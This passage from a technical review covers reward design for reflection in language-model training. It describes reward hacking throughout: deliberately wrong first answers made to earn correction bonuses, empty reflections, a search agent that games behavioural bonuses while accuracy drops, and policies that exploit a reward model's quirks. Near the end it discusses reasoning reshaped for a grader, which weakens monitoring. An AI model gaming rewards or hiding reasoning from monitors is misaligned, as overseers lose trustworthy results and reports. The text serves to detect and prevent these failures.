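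GRPO treats the first and final answers as one trajectory, so they share an advantage and the exploit is possible in principle. It does not train on the objection, so the policy earns nothing for raising weak objections. With the weights that Abbasloo and Cheng used, the reward is

$$R = \beta r_2 + 0.4\,v + r_1 - 0.5\,C - 0.5\,S$$

Here $r_1$ is 1 if the first answer is correct, $r_2$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, and $v$ is 1 if the ruling on the objection is correct. $C$ is 1 if the policy gives up a right first answer for a wrong final one. $S$ is 1 if the first and final answers are both wrong but the objection's answer was right. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2 if the first answer and the objection's answer are both wrong, because the policy then has to find the right answer by itself, and 1 otherwise. If the program cannot parse the first answer or the ruling, the whole reward is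 −0.75.

From the formula, a rollout with a correct ruling earns:

| First answer | Objection's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 0.4 |

An incorrect ruling lowers each figure by 0.4. A wrong first answer can at best match the reward for a right one, so making a deliberate error doesn't increase the reward unless it makes a right final answer more likely. The best case is also rare, as the trained Qwen model ended with the right answer only 4.3% of the time when both the policy and its challenger were wrong.

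### What Self-Disagreement achieved

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on questions that the untrained model answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. For Qwen, 476 of 2,629 questions qualified. They also trained each model for accuracy alone and with their own version of SCoRe. The first two columns below are averages over nine benchmarks, on which each model faced its own objections. The last two come from 327 other questions with 17 challengers:

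| Model and training | First answer | Final answer | Holds when right | Yields when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 54.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| Qwen, SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 49.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma, none | 27.0% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma, accuracy only | 37.0% | 23.1% | 21.1% | 92.8% |
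| Gemma, SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% | 28.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 36.9% | 37.8% | 89.5% | 55.4% |

The untrained models accepted most objections, right or wrong, and lost accuracy as a result. After Self-Disagreement training, they kept nearly nine in ten of their right answers but accepted only about half of the correct objections. On the benchmarks, their final answers were at most a point more accurate than their first ones. As with SCoRe on MATH, most of the benefit comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

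Part of this is a shift towards keeping the first answer, which helps because the challengers were wrong more often than the Qwen model was. To separate judgement from stubbornness, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained and untrained models the same first answers and objections, then averaged how often each model correctly held its answer and how often it correctly yielded. Self-Disagreement raised this average by 5.1 points on Qwen and 17.2 on Gemma. Instructing the untrained models to keep their first answers did not close the gap.

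The two penalties control the balance between holding and yielding. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for holding wrongly from 0.5 to 2, the model held correctly 5.3 points less often and yielded correctly 6.5 points more often, with no clear change in the average of the two rates. A developer can therefore use the penalties to trade one kind of mistake for the other, but not to make the model better at telling valid objections from invalid ones.

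The comparison with SCoRe is informative but not entirely fair, because this test measures how a model responds to an opponent, while SCoRe trains a model to recheck its answers without one.

### How to detect planted errors

According to an appendix, the exploit "has been observed in this codebase". The appendix does not identify the reward that caused it or give the size of the drop in first-answer accuracy, so the observation is a useful warning but cannot be used to measure the effect.

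Abbasloo and Cheng also check whether the policy sacrificed its first answers. At matched training steps, first-answer accuracy did not fall in the runs that used objections. They rightly call this a weak check, because training raised that accuracy in every run, which could hide a smaller loss. Comparison with the accuracy-only run is a stronger check. Self-Disagreement's first answers were 1.5 points better than that run's on Qwen and 0.1 points worse on Gemma, so there is no sign that the policy sacrificed them.

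The second control measures how often the final answer copies the answer given in the objection. The rate was 69% when only the first answer was rewarded, and 39% to 42% in runs that also rewarded the ruling on the objection. In the third control, fewer than 2% of answers were unreadable, except for SCoRe's first attempts on Gemma. A policy that rejected every valid objection would pass all three controls, so the reward must also penalise wrongly keeping the first answer.

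The formula for a reward is not enough to tell whether a model will game it. One reward variant halves the reward for a right first answer and adds 0.3 for a correction the model makes by itself. By my count, a self-made correction earns 2.7 and two right answers earn 1.9, so the model should gain by getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it. After 150 steps, however, first-answer accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 71.0% under the main reward, a difference of one question in 327. This was a single short run, and a longer one might have ended differently.

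Developers could make the test more sensitive by using only problems that the model almost always solved before training, because new errors in its first answers to these are hard to explain except as gaming. If the prompt announces a second attempt, they can also ask for a single final answer instead and check whether accuracy rises above that of the first attempts. In safety training, they can similarly count the harmful drafts produced before reflection at each stage.

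### Reflections that change nothing

Under REFLECTOR's reward, the policy can earn the bonus without making any error, by reflecting on a refusal and then refusing again. This decorative reflection is easier than making deliberate errors to correct, and reasoning models already do something similar without being rewarded for it.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 rollouts from each model. A language model marked every place where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The paper counted the text between two successive answers as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and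 raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% confirmation rate is not strong evidence that the reviews accomplish little, because if most first answers are right, a perfect reviewer would also confirm most of them. Counting every reflection separately also raises the rate, since one correction followed by five confirmations counts as 83% confirmation. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be more useful.

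These models had no reward specifically for reflection, so the figures describe a baseline without such a reward. A bonus for merely including a reflection would mostly reinforce confirmations, because most of the policy's reflections are confirmations.

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflective examples. They took correct rollouts that reached the right answer more than six times, made six versions by cutting them after each of the first six answers, and fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on each version. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and reflections for 0.3. This matches Bensal and colleagues' finding that training on reflections mostly improved first tries.

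Kang and colleagues also cut rollouts short and made the model answer immediately. Its answer differed from the one it had just reached in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They had selected rollouts that kept returning to the right answer, so this rate would probably be higher in ordinary rollouts.

### Intervening on reflections

Counting how often reflections change an answer shows how often they matter, but only an intervention can show whether a better reflection would have helped. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from Beacon's, labelled more than 277,000 steps of maths reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. They also examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another reasoning model, made after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ's fixed none and made three correct answers wrong.

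They then took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after that answer and prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model corrected 43 of the 62 answers. A model that reflects superficially by default may therefore be capable of deeper reflection.

However, every case in the experiment began with a wrong answer, so a prompt that made the model change its answer could raise accuracy but not lower it. Kumar and colleagues' untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones when told that there might be an error, and a reflection prompt could have the same effect. The experiment also had no group that retried without the richer prompt. A fair test would include such a group, along with cases that begin with right answers.

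Another intervention from the same paper can test a reflection directly. It replaces one step of a successful solution with an incompatible one, lets the model continue, and measures how often the model still succeeds. If it usually does, the step is dispensable. On ten questions, the average necessity score was 0.41 for the original solutions and 0.88 after Chen and colleagues removed dispensable steps. Ten questions are too few for a general estimate, but developers could apply the method to the reflections that a reward has reinforced. They should also repeat it for each new model, because the newer MiniMax-M2 monitored its own reasoning more effectively than DeepSeek-R1.

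Where no answer key exists, one can still check whether the revision fixes the fault that the reflection identified. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying published ones. The models then explained why their invalid questions had failed and tried again. On average, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85.4% of the failed retries failed in the same way as before. This figure was 84.4% after an explanation and 88.8% after a plain request to try again, so the explanations made little difference to the kind of mistake.

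### When good behaviour pays more than being right

A training run for a search agent clearly shows the danger of rewarding behaviour separately from results. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), cited earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, describes the run. The reward scored answers by their overlap with a reference, with a bonus for basing answers on the retrieved text and penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The bonus and penalties applied whether or not the answer was right.

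The agent improved at first. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score kept rising, to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent looked good on the behavioural measures, with about 88% of its answers based on what it had retrieved. Training broke down at step 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run broke down again at step 1,416.

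The fix was a gate. If $F$ is the overlap score, from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the sum of the behavioural terms, the new reward is

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Unlike an all-or-nothing gate, it gives the model some credit for good behaviour when its answer is partly right. It also removes the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so wasteful searching does not lower the reward in that case.

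According to Verma, the gate stopped the hacking. In the ablations, the agent's performance declined without the gate, but the run did not collapse. Removing all the behavioural terms led to collapse and excessive tool calls. The extra terms were useful as long as they depended on correctness. These runs come from one person and none of them rewarded reflection, so they show that the mechanism occurs in practice but not how often it affects reflection rewards.

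Limiting the reflection bonus to correct rollouts stops the policy from sacrificing accuracy to earn it, but the policy can still collect the bonus by adding a needless review to problems it solves anyway. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on the difference the reflection makes. Multi-Layer GRPO does this by comparing continuations of the same first answer. When the first answer is right, a continuation that confirms it at length earns no more than one that confirms it briefly.

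Another option is to make the reflection contain a claim that a program can check, such as Self-Disagreement's ruling on the objection. When Abbasloo and Cheng required the ruling but did not reward it, Qwen yielded wrongly on 2.9% of questions, compared with 1.0% when a correct ruling earned a reward. They also tried replacing the objections with a fixed complaint about rigour that named no specific fault. Training on this complaint raised final accuracy on the benchmarks by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for real objections, so nearly half of the gain came from practice at being contradicted.

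### Pleasing the judge

A judge that scores quality or safety has its own biases, and training can push the policy towards them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, where they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks without answer keys, replying as a counsellor and writing short stories. In each task, a reward model fitted to human preferences supplied the score, and a separate benchmark measured quality.

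In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The benchmark score ended at 3.37 for counselling, down from a peak of 3.69, and at 54.8 for stories, down from a peak of 58.9. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Neither habit is necessarily harmful on its own, but training had spread them to almost every context.

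Their remedy, Dynalize, writes new penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent rollouts and looks for bad habits among those with positive advantages, which training is about to reinforce. It can add one penalty each time. A judge then checks every rollout against the current list, and the reward becomes

$$R = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties that apply. The program drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it. Final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, both higher than the best that training on the reward model alone had reached.

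GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged the main counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. When Kimi-K3 judged it instead, the final scores were 4.06 with Dynalize and 3.54 without it, so this overlap does not explain the improvement.

Correcting the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the exploited habits to the reward model's 30,000 training examples and started again. The policy developed mostly different habits, and the benchmark score declined as before. Training on whole conversations didn't prevent the decline either. Dynalize has limits too, because it can only penalise a habit after the policy has started to show it, and its penalties depend on another judge.

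The same mechanism would favour whatever kind of reflection the judge overrates, such as a solemn paragraph about ethics before a refusal. This is an inference from how these rewards work, and this experiment did not measure it. Gated rewards do not solve the problem if the judge also controls the gate.

Developers can detect gaming by scoring saved rollouts throughout training with a judge or benchmark not used in the reward, and looking for the point where its scores diverge from the reward. Ma and colleagues ran this kind of check when they rescored REFLECTOR with other judges, but mostly on the finished model. Developers can also track, without a judge, how often particular openings and phrases occur in responses to held-out prompts.

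### Reasoning written for the grader

When the reward depends on a grader's assessment of the reasoning, training changes the reasoning to raise the grade. The policy may learn to reason better, but it may also learn to leave out reasoning that the grader dislikes and still act on it. People who monitor the model by reading its reasoning would then miss what was left out. Reflection rewards raise this concern directly because they grade part of the reasoning.

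A developer can hide the reasoning from the grader and score only the answer, which removes the model's direct incentive to write reasoning for the grader. OpenAI's *Towards Safety Cases for Frontier AI Training* (September 2026) describes hiding the chain of thought from its automated graders.

Leaving the reasoning unscored does not isolate it completely. In the story-writing experiment, the reward model did not score the reasoning, yet the share of reasoning traces that named the forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that habits rewarded in the answer can spread to the reasoning because the answer is conditioned on it. Trajectory-level credit also applies the answer's advantage to the reasoning, so training changes the reasoning even if no grader reads it. Naming a forum is harmless, and the experiment does not show a model concealing anything.

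There are also good reasons to score the reasoning. A reward for the final answer alone can reinforce a harmful plan that comes before a refusal, which matters whenever users can read the reasoning or an attacker can extract it. Scoring the reasoning can also improve the answers, as it did in SaFeR-VLM.

The strength of each argument depends on what the text is for. The developer has good reason to score a reflection that the user receives, because its quality matters in its own right. But if the reasoning exists mainly so that people can monitor the model, scoring it may make it less useful for monitoring. A compromise is to base the reward only on a short statement that a program can check, such as Self-Disagreement's ruling or SafeGRPO's risk labels.

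Some evidence suggests that such statements can stay informative. Abbasloo and Cheng's trained policy accepted 41.8% of objections on the training questions, where 39.5% were correct, and 62.0% on a held-out set, where 60.4% were correct. For a policy without a reward for the ruling, the acceptance rate differed from the share of correct objections by 24 and 17 points. A policy that always gave the same ruling could not have come close to the correct share on both sets, although matching that share does not prove that the individual rulings were right.

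Asking another model to grade the reasoning is a weaker check. Abbasloo and Cheng had three models assess whether the final answers came from real reasoning, but caution that this method cannot distinguish good reasoning from good presentation. A better test would be to train two policies with the same answer reward, score the reasoning of only one, and then run both on tasks where a program can detect misconduct without reading the reasoning. If a monitor that reads the reasoning catches a smaller share of the misconduct in the policy whose reasoning was scored, the scoring has made that reasoning less useful for oversight.
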